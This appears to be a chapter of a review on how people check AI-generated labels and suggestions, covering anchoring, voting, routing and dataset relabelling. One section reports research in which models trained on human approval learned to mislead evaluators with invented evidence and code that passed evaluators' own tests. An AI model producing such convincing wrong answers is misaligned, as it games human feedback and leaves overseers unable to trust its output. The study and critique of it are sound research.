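None of those tasks had an agreed answer key, so they can't show how often people accept a plainly wrong suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the correct figures for this task.

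Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the statement was correct. Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on such tables. This let them control how many errors appeared and where.

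Every participant checked the same ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Beck and colleagues calculated their main performance measures from the other seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

Reviewers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong cell, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules were on every screen. The rules required, among other things, that a figure cover the whole company and be in tonnes.

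Random guessing would have caught about half of the rule errors. People seem to accept a figure when they find it in the right place, without checking whether it is the right kind of figure. A reviewer could miss the stray 3 in the soda problem for the same reason.

Limited knowledge also led reviewers to reject correct suggestions. The suggestion for a table from BlackBerry was right, but recognising this required knowing two different ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of reviewers judged it correctly. These rates may not hold for reviewers in general, because at most seven tables contained errors, so each rate comes from very few examples.

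### Pay, first impressions and attitudes

Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer didn't improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing as well as they could. The last explanation fits the rule errors, since a bonus wouldn't help reviewers who didn't know the rules.

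People who had just seen three wrong suggestions early in the task were about as likely to accept the next wrong one as people who had seen three right ones. A developer therefore can't assume that planting a few mistakes at the start will make reviewers more careful, at least in a task of ten screens. Trust might grow or fade over days of work, but this experiment was too short to show that.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a short questionnaire about AI and automation, which the researchers presented as a separate study. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may be responsible.

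Beck and colleagues regard the participants who hadn't answered the questionnaire as the people a developer would normally recruit, and this group performed much like the enthusiasts. Beck and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if AI researchers like AI more than most people do, they are worse than average at finding faults in its output.

### What a control group adds

Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, and they list this as a limitation. Their results show how often people accept wrong suggestions, but not how often the suggestions caused the mistakes. Someone without a suggestion might have picked the same wrong figure.

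*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) included a group that worked without the model's help. On 76 questions that the model had answered wrongly, this group was right 19.3% of the time, and people with one form of the model's help were right 24.6% of the time. That difference could be due to chance. On 46 questions that the model had answered correctly, the same help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. The questions the model got wrong were mostly too hard for people as well, so seeing a wrong suggestion did not measurably lower their accuracy.

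In the same study, however, a person's approval was only weak evidence that a suggestion was right. Participants adopted 77% of the right suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones, which the study interprets as overreliance. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions, or 38%, so a suggestion that a person had adopted was right about 43% of the time, only 5 percentage points more than the model's suggestions overall. People would presumably tell right suggestions from wrong ones more reliably on easier questions, but developers need review most where the model is likely to fail.

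### The cost of making people supply the correction

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The abstract reports that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions, but some of the suggestions they left alone were correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's, 68% against 66%. In the regression, which adjusts for participants' characteristics, accuracy was unchanged, because rejecting fewer correct suggestions made up for missing more incorrect ones. A reader who saw only the abstract would probably assume that accuracy fell.

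Whether the requirement is harmful depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose it raises undercorrection by 6 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 8. (These figures are invented, but consistent with unchanged accuracy.) With four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, as in the experiment, the two effects cancel. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the same changes raise accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, because reviewers have many more right suggestions to spoil. But the changes also let through six more wrong suggestions per thousand reviewed. A developer who discards whatever reviewers reject may care more about those six than about the right ones they no longer reject.

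### How many errors remain, and when a vote helps

The catch rates can be used to estimate how many errors remain in a reviewed dataset. Suppose 10% of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and reviewers never reject a right one. If the errors are all in the digits, reviewers catch 82 and miss 18, so they accept 918 items, of which 2.0% are wrong. If the errors all break the rules, reviewers miss 69 and accept 969 items, of which 7.1% are wrong. In general, with an error rate e and a catch rate c, the share of accepted items that are wrong is e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

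Both datasets would carry the same description, that a person had checked every item, but review removed about four fifths of the errors in the first and less than a third in the second.

An obvious response is to hire more reviewers and go with the majority. If five people judge independently and each catches an error with probability c, the chance that at least three of them catch it is 10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵. The table applies this to the three kinds of error, again with 10% of suggestions wrong and no right ones rejected:

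| Kind of error | One reviewer catches | Wrong among accepted items | A majority of five catches | Wrong among items the majority accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 82% | 2.0% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Wrong cell | 77% | 2.5% | 92% | 0.9% |
| Rules | 31% | 7.1% | 18% | 8.4% |

Majority voting cancels out individual slips when a typical reviewer is right more often than not. But when most reviewers make the same mistake, they outvote the few who noticed it, so for rule errors, paying five people instead of one makes the dataset worse.

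The 96% is also optimistic because it assumes the five reviewers decide independently, when they are all anchored by the same suggestion. If they always made the same decision, the majority would catch 82%, the same as a single reviewer, even though they agreed perfectly.

The minority of reviewers who catch a rule error are still useful, because a developer could send an item to a specialist whenever at least one of the five reviewers objects. If the reviewers judge independently, the specialist would then see 84% of the rule errors. However, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, the specialist would also see about 41% of the correct items.

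### When a model learns from approval

In the cases described so far, the generator's errors stay the same while people review them. In practice, developers often train the next model on output that people approve, which can change the errors it makes.

If half of a generator's mistakes are digit errors and half are rule errors, reviewers with the catch rates above remove 82% of the digit errors and 31% of the rule errors, so 79% of the errors left in the approved data are rule errors. If the next model makes its mistakes in those proportions and reviewers check its output too, rule errors rise to 94% of the errors left. Successive models make fewer mistakes in total, but the share that reviewers catch drops from 57% to 42% and then to 34%. This happens even though the reviewers are as careful as before, because training on approved data has taught the models to avoid the errors that reviewers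 notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect with real evaluators. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the method behind InstructGPT. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and had people assess answers the models gave before and after training, without telling them which model each answer came from.

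In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it and two possible answers. It chose one answer and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They then gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes per question and access to the passage.

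In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for this task. A pilot study had shown that people usually try two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

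| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing. They hadn't become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

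If half of the answers were wrong and people approved 80% of the right ones, then with the first reward model, wrong answers would make up 34% of the approved data before training and 45% after. The approval rate would also have risen, so the developer might think the generator had improved.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had convinced them. The original reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. The trained model's arguments were consistent and contained more plausible made-up evidence. In one case, the evaluator's stated reason for agreeing was a set of invented economic statistics about open-access publishing.

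The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators found this code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of these tests, while the original model's usually failed the first. One such program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

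### A dispute about the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had very little chance of answering correctly in the reading experiment. The program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during reinforcement learning. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they couldn't check the answers. Under these conditions, the model could learn little from training except how to sound convincing.

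Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences. They used a newer Llama model that could handle long texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the choice of model.

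In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers without the computing power of the largest laboratories also shorten texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. A good deal of human review does work this way, but the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction.

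The rerun had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether a model that is right 72% of the time is more persuasive than its predecessor in the other 28%. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces this result by default. The reading experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model learns to persuade when its training signal can't depend on the truth. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this, because models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

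The programming result is harder to attribute to faults in the experiment. Its code shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults accounted for most of the effect. The result comes from only ten students, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

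## Tests of other ways to divide the work between people and models

People tend to accept a finished answer when they see one. A developer can also use a model to point out faults, gather evidence, give a second opinion after a person has answered, or choose which items a person should check. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements against a control group, while others are little more than proposals.

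### Critiques and evidence

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write critiques of summaries so that people would find more of the flaws, according to *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024). In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

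The critics also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to break correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

A critique still gives the reviewer a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers do better with less assistance than that. People judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working unassisted.

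On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of raters. Individual raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% of these sentences correctly, against 69.3% for a group that worked without help in the same period. Seeing this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without).

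Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than unassisted raters. A quotation gives a rater something new to judge, and it can be useful even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the soda problem, this would mean highlighting the sentence about how much each guest drinks without showing the answer, 11.

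In a later round, quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. By then the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

Practice may also account for about half of the study's main result, a two-point gain in accuracy when people had the quotations. Jain and colleagues used the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted people and 91.3% with assisted people. But the unassisted votes came from the first round and the assisted votes from a later one. With unassisted votes from the last round, the combination was right 90.3% of the time.

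### Fewer corrections where the model is wrong

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model Claude Sonnet. The raters' answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

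The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly moved, at 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions, but the figures changed a good deal when split by whether the model was right:

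| Kind of help | People's accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidates | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | +7.3 points |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it | +11.5 points |

With Sonnet's candidates, the share of all questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, a drop that would barely have shown in overall accuracy.

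Even a list that contained the right answer did not help much. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. They couldn't see how Sonnet had ranked the candidates, so the rationales may have persuaded them to pick wrong answers. Gemini's method became ordinary review again, because Gemini supplied answers to 96% of the smaller questions when the main questions were about different cultures.

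Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the effect. They also tested each kind of help with only one model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* had found no measurable loss of accuracy on questions its model got wrong, but people did badly on those questions even without help, so they had less to lose.

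### Recording the person's answer first

Hiding the model's answer at first keeps people from anchoring on it. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that people over-rely on AI advice less when they have to make an initial decision before seeing it.

The language-learning company Duolingo used this order for *WhoSaidIt*, its dataset of facts about speakers. In each of 11 languages, one trained annotator labelled short texts, for example by whether the speaker was a parent. A senior expert then audited random items and reviewed selected cases where the model disagreed with the annotator. If a text was still ambiguous, the annotator's label stood.

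A second opinion is useful here because people and models made different mistakes. People often overlooked attributes that the text only implied, while models tended to infer too much from single words. For example, a model might label a speaker as a parent because the text mentioned somebody's mother. An expert who sees both answers can fix either kind of mistake.

The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* were not fully independent of the model, because GPT-4o had helped develop their guidelines. It looked for patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language, and experts reviewed and combined its observations. A model can therefore influence labels through the guidelines even when its answers are hidden. The study also had no comparison group that saw the model's answers first, so it can't show how much the order mattered. Asking for the person's judgment first is one of the designs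 that Shi and colleagues say researchers still need to test on such tasks.

Even without that evidence, having annotators label before they see the model's suggestion leaves a better record. If an annotator writes 14, sees the model's 11 and changes the answer, the developer has both the first answer and the revised one. Scoring a model against the first answers avoids the circularity that inflated scores in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. But the first pass takes as long as ordinary labelling.

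### A judge who doesn't know the source

*When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) replaced some of the human annotators with a model. The 1,615 claims came from messages on a white supremacist forum. A person and the open model OLMo2-32B separately classified each claim as worth fact-checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual. The person did not see the model's labels. The model classified each claim three times, and its most common label was used. When the person and the model agreed, their label became final. Otherwise, a second person saw both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and could choose either label or the third category.

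This judge settled 754 claims (47%), siding with the first annotator on 589 and with the model on 138. Hiding a label's source is easier than hiding a written answer's, because a label has no style to reveal the model. But no judge saw the sources, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them made a difference.

Ocampo and colleagues compared the finished labels with a fully human set, in which three people labelled every claim and a fourth settled three-way disagreements. Cohen's κ between the two sets was 0.80. The new design needed about 2,400 human judgments, compared with 4,900 for the fully human set.

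Much of the agreement between the two sets, a κ of 0.80, probably reflects the first annotator, who contributed to both. In the new design, the final label matched that annotator's own label on 1,450 claims (90%), and in the human set the annotator had one of three votes. Pairs of annotators who worked separately had a κ of only 0.49 to 0.63. Comparing the first annotator's labels alone with the human set would show how much the model and the judge added.

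### Two conflicting outputs

In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) uses two models for the first pass and a person only where the models disagree. The task was to copy names, addresses and consulting hours from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Claude and Qwen models transcribed each page, the software accepted the entries that matched, and a person checked the rest against the page image. A second person did the same for transcriptions by Llama and Grok models, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results.

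Yi checked accuracy on one 380-field page against a transcript that two people had made without any model. The individual models got 4% to 14% of the words wrong. The two sets had error rates of 3.0% and 0.8% after the first reviews, and the rate was 0.3% after the final review. The first two reviewers changed 18% and 26% of the fields, and the final reviewer changed 4%. The final reviewer was also one of the first two, and Yi did not compare this method with another use of the same amount of labour.

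Yi argues that showing reviewers two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring, but didn't test this. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which one group of raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters did not over-rely on the model, but they were no more accurate than people without help. Two conflicting outputs may help more in transcription, where a reviewer can check which one matches the page.

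### Letting a model choose what people check

A model can also choose which items people label without showing them its own answers. Megagon Labs summarises a 2024 version by its researchers and Xinru Wang, in which a language model labels each text and explains its choice. A small second model then estimates how reliable each label is, using about 150 features of the text, the label and the explanation. People relabel the items with the lowest scores. These scores identified wrong labels better than a common measure of the language model's own uncertainty.

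To test what relabelers should see, the researchers showed some only the text, some the text and the model's label, and some the text, the label and the explanation. Showing both the label and the explanation raised accuracy on one of two tasks, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other. Wrong labels made people less accurate, with or without an explanation. This matters particularly in a routing system, which deliberately sends people the items the model is most likely to get wrong.

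Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, applied routing to two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. They first audited 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items by hand and found wrong translations in about 42% of each sample, although the makers of MALLS had described its test items as human-checked. Correcting the datasets raised the scores of three language models by 11 to 23 percentage points, so much of the models' apparent failure was due to errors in the reference labels.

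In the routing test, a model judged each translation correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement for any it didn't accept. A reviewer would check the uncertain items first, then the rejected ones, then the accepted ones. With Google's Gemma 4 as the judge, a reviewer had to check 20% of the items in FOLIO to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 76% when checking the original data in random order. For MALLS, the figures were 5% and 76%.

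The order of checking explains only part of the saving, because the model's replacements had already fixed many errors before the reviewer started. When the model instead translated every FOLIO sentence from scratch and the reviewer checked the results in random order, the reviewer had to check 61% of the items to reach 90%.

The reviewer was also simulated, and always corrected errors. Real reviewers would fix fewer, as the emissions experiment showed. Brunello and colleagues used real people for the audit, but not to test the routing. More than 97% of the translations Gemma accepted were correct, which suggests the model can separate good translations from bad ones on this task.

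In other tests, a model's confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help for deciding whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination by its test score, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using whichever of the two was more accurate. A right answer from Sonnet had a 73% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and a right answer from Gemini had a 68% chance. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the chance would be 50%.

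The designs differ a great deal in how much human work they need and how well researchers have tested them:

| Design | Items people judged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Person labels first (*WhoSaidIt*) | All | No group that saw the model's answer first |
| Blind judge (Ocampo and colleagues) | All once, 47% a second time | A fully human set that shared an annotator |
| Two outputs (Yi) | Fields on which the models or reviewers disagreed | A manual transcript of one page |
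| Confidence routing (Jain and colleagues) | 15% | People alone and AI alone |
| Flagged items first (Brunello and colleagues) | 20% to reach 90% accuracy on FOLIO | Random order, with a simulated reviewer |

### Errors on which everyone agrees

Routing by disagreement can't catch a mistake when both labellers make the same one. In Yi's example from the directories, a hyphen at a line break in the name Taibout looked like a faded letter. Claude and Qwen both wrote "Taitbout", so the software accepted it. Llama made the same mistake and Grok made a different one, so their disagreement went to a person, who chose "Taitbout". The results from the two pairs of models now matched, and the error reached the final dataset.

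If two labellers err independently, with error rates e₁ and e₂, both are wrong on a share e₁e₂ of the items. Yi puts the rates at 8.7% and 4.4%, which gives less than 0.4%. But when errors are correlated, the share is

e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where φ is the correlation between the two labellers' errors. Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Their questions were harder than copying a directory, but the figures give a sense of scale. This is what they would mean for 1,000 yes-or-no items if each labeller were wrong on 10%:

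| Relation between the errors | Items sent to a judge | Wrong labels that no judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (φ = 0) | 180 | 10 |
| A person and a model (φ = 0.41) | 106 | 47 |
| Two models (φ = 0.60) | 72 | 64 |

The more alike the labellers are, the less work the judge has and the more errors remain. Yi expects the design to need less human effort as models improve and agree more often. But models can also agree more often because they have learned from the same data, and a developer who sees only the agreement rate can't tell which is the cause.

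Routing by a single model's confidence has a similar weakness. Based on the accuracies that Jain and colleagues report, the fact-checker misjudged roughly 236 sentences. Only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. The fact-checker was confident about the other 125, more than half of its errors.

Developers can look for such errors by having people check a random sample of the accepted items. Yi did this with 60 fields from a larger set of pages and found no mistakes. This suggests that errors are rare, but a sample of 60 would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time even if one accepted field in 20 were wrong.

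### Correcting a total with a random sample

A random sample can do more than reveal a problem. In prediction-powered inference, a small set of human labels corrects a total calculated from a much larger set of machine labels. If mᵢ is the machine's label for item i and hⱼ is the human label for sampled item j, then

estimate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ).

The first term is the average machine label over all N items. The second estimates the machine's bias as the average difference between human and machine labels on n randomly drawn items.

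For instance, a model might mark 30% of 100,000 documents as toxic. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, it also marks 30%, but people who label the sample independently mark 24%. The estimate for the full set is 30 + (24 − 30), or 24%. If the sample happened to contain more toxic documents, so that the model marked 31% and people marked 25%, the estimate would still be 30 + (25 − 31), or 24%. The human labels alone would have given 25%.

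The method depends on independent labels. If reviewers see the machine's labels and correct only a fifth of the gap, they mark 28.8% of the sample as toxic, and the estimate becomes 30 + (28.8 − 30), or 28.8%. It also looks more precise than the correct estimate. Suppose the machine wrongly marks 8% of all documents as toxic and misses another 2%, and anchored reviewers fix a fifth of each kind of error. The results are then approximately as follows:

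| Labels used | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent human labels only | 24% | ±2.6 points |
| Machine labels, corrected with independent labels | 24% | ±1.9 points |
| Machine labels, corrected by anchored reviewers | 28.8% | ±0.9 points |

The margin in the last row is small because the reviewers rarely disagreed with the machine, and the formula treats rare disagreement as a sign that the machine is accurate. The interval is far from the true value of 24%.

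In the second row, accurate machine labels nearly halve the number of human labels needed to reach the same margin. If the machine were wrong on 25% of the documents instead of 10%, the margin would be about ±3.1 points, and the developer would do better to ignore its labels. Some versions of the method therefore adjust how much weight the machine labels get.

The sample must also be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities that the calculation accounts for. Checking only the items on which a person and a model disagree would exaggerate the model's error rate and miss the errors both make. The method corrects the total but not the individual labels, so a developer can use it to estimate how much of a dataset is toxic but not to identify which documents to remove.

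### Wrong conclusions from mostly accurate labels

Social scientists often use machine labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published datasets, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels. They counted a conclusion from machine labels as wrong if it differed from the one from human labels on whether a difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

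GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall risk weights the two kinds of case equally, so it was (26% + 32% + 4%)/2, or 31%. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%.

Mostly accurate labels can still mislead if the errors are more common in one group. In an invented example, 20% of the texts from each of two parties discuss the economy. A model finds all of these, but also wrongly marks 2% of the first party's other texts and 8% of the second party's. It labels 96% of all the texts correctly, but the measured share is 21.6% for the first party and 26.4% for the second. With 2,000 texts from each, that difference would be highly statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues found a real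 case in which a model's labels had an F1 score of 93% on a task but still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses.

Someone who wants a particular result can also search for it. By choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts per task, the researchers could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. They could hide a real difference in 98% of cases and reverse it in 68%. They recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

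The study also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some machine labels with human ones still produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases where no real difference existed. Using 100 randomly chosen human labels and no machine labels lowered this to about 10%. Confidence-Driven Inference, a method related to prediction-powered inference that also adjusts how much weight it gives the machine labels, achieved the intended 5% with 100 human labels.

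But the corrected methods missed far more real differences than uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, no correction did better than using 1,000 human labels alone, which lowered the overall risk to about 20%, although the corrections are meant to get more out of the same human labels. The quality of the machine labels probably explains part of this. Their average F1 scores ranged from about 20% to above 80% depending on the task, and the toxicity example shows that poor machine labels can add more noise than information. When human labels were very scarce, labels from a strong model helped.

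The researchers treated the human labels as free of errors and removed items on which annotators disagreed, so the test was cleaner than most real projects. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also much weaker than current ones, and newer models may well lead to fewer wrong conclusions. Within the study, though, the gains shrank as models got larger. For Llama models, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk of wrong conclusions by about 14 percentage points, and going to 70 billion lowered it by only 5 more.

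## Datasets built by people confirming proposals

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. Its builders had people check proposals from web searches, long before developers could ask a language model for labels. Researchers have since relabelled parts of it several times, so its history shows what happens to a dataset over many years when people mostly confirm a machine's proposals. Two later text datasets, WANLI and Anthropic's model-written evaluations, used a language model instead of a search engine.

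### One photograph and two questions

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was built. The builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for each class name and its synonyms. The search term became the proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then saw a description of one class and a grid of images. They selected every image that contained an object of that class and were told to ignore other objects. An image stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority selected it.

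The workers could remove an image but not rename it, and they didn't know what the other classes were.

Asking people "Is this an X?" produces a different dataset from asking "What is this?", even when nobody makes a mistake. For example, a photograph of a soldier in uniform wearing a pickelhaube, the old German spiked helmet, fits two ImageNet classes, "pickelhaube" and "military uniform". If a search for either class finds the photograph, workers truthfully confirm that it shows that class, and it enters the dataset under that label. Someone asked "What is this?" would probably choose the uniform, which takes up more of the picture.

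Even when a picture contains only one object, workers may also confirm a wrong label because they can't tell similar classes apart. ImageNet has 24 classes of terrier, and most people can't distinguish them all. Suppose, using invented rates, that a search returns the wrong breed 20% of the time, and workers accept 95% of the right dogs and 80% of the wrong ones. About 17% of the accepted images would still show the wrong breed. Workers who had to pick from a list of terriers would make mistakes too, but their disagreements would let the builders see that the breed was in doubt.

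### What people chose when they could compare

Tsipras and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original question with more labels. They drew 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use to test models. For each image, they took the original label and the top five guesses of ten image models, about 14 different labels in all, and asked people about each one separately. For nearly 40% of the images, people confirmed another label at least as often as the original. Even when people saw only one object in an image, they sometimes confirmed as many as ten labels for it.

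Confirmation often couldn't single out the original label, so the search engine had in effect determined it. The share of wrong labels may still be lower than 40%, because some images contain several objects, some classes are near-synonyms, and some people said yes to a similar-looking animal.

The researchers then showed other people the most frequently confirmed labels side by side, and had them choose one for each object and name the main object. These people selected far fewer labels, and found two or more objects in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of those, the majority named a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. Across all 10,000 images, their label for the main object matched ImageNet's only about 80% of the time, although the original label was among their options.

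Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, also relabelled the validation set using candidates from models. They chose six of 19 image models, whose combined guesses covered 97.1% of the labels that experts had given to 256 test images. Five people then judged each image with up to eight candidates shown together, answering yes, no or maybe for each. This was still confirmation, but a person who sees "quill" next to "feather boa" can tell that the second fits better.

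Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without a new check whenever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for people to judge. This was a sensible way to save work, but the models had learned from labels produced by the same pipeline, so they could all agree with one of its mistakes.

The new labels showed how closely models had adapted to the old ones. Most ImageNet photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all separate classes. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two recent models matched it 71% of the time, which suggests they had learned which of several correct answers the pipeline tended to record. Beyer and colleagues also looked at images where a model and the original label disagreed and the new labels agreed with only one of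 them. For early models, the new labels usually agreed with the original label, but for the best recent models, they agreed with the model more than half the time.

### Corrections that disagree

Choosing among labels doesn't help if the labels are ambiguous or overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found domestic cats, South American wild cats and tigers in the class "tiger cat". An image model classified nearly a quarter of that class's training images as tigers. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes for what is now the same thing. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the class contains sunglasses, which also have their own class. A worker who sees a picture of sunglasses and the word "sunglass" will naturally confirm the label.

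Kisel and colleagues also compared several earlier attempts to correct the validation set. They found that 57.2% of the images had been checked by more than one study, but only 33% of the whole set had received identical labels from every study that checked them. Each study interpreted the classes in its own way, so its "corrected" labels partly reflected a new set of conventions.

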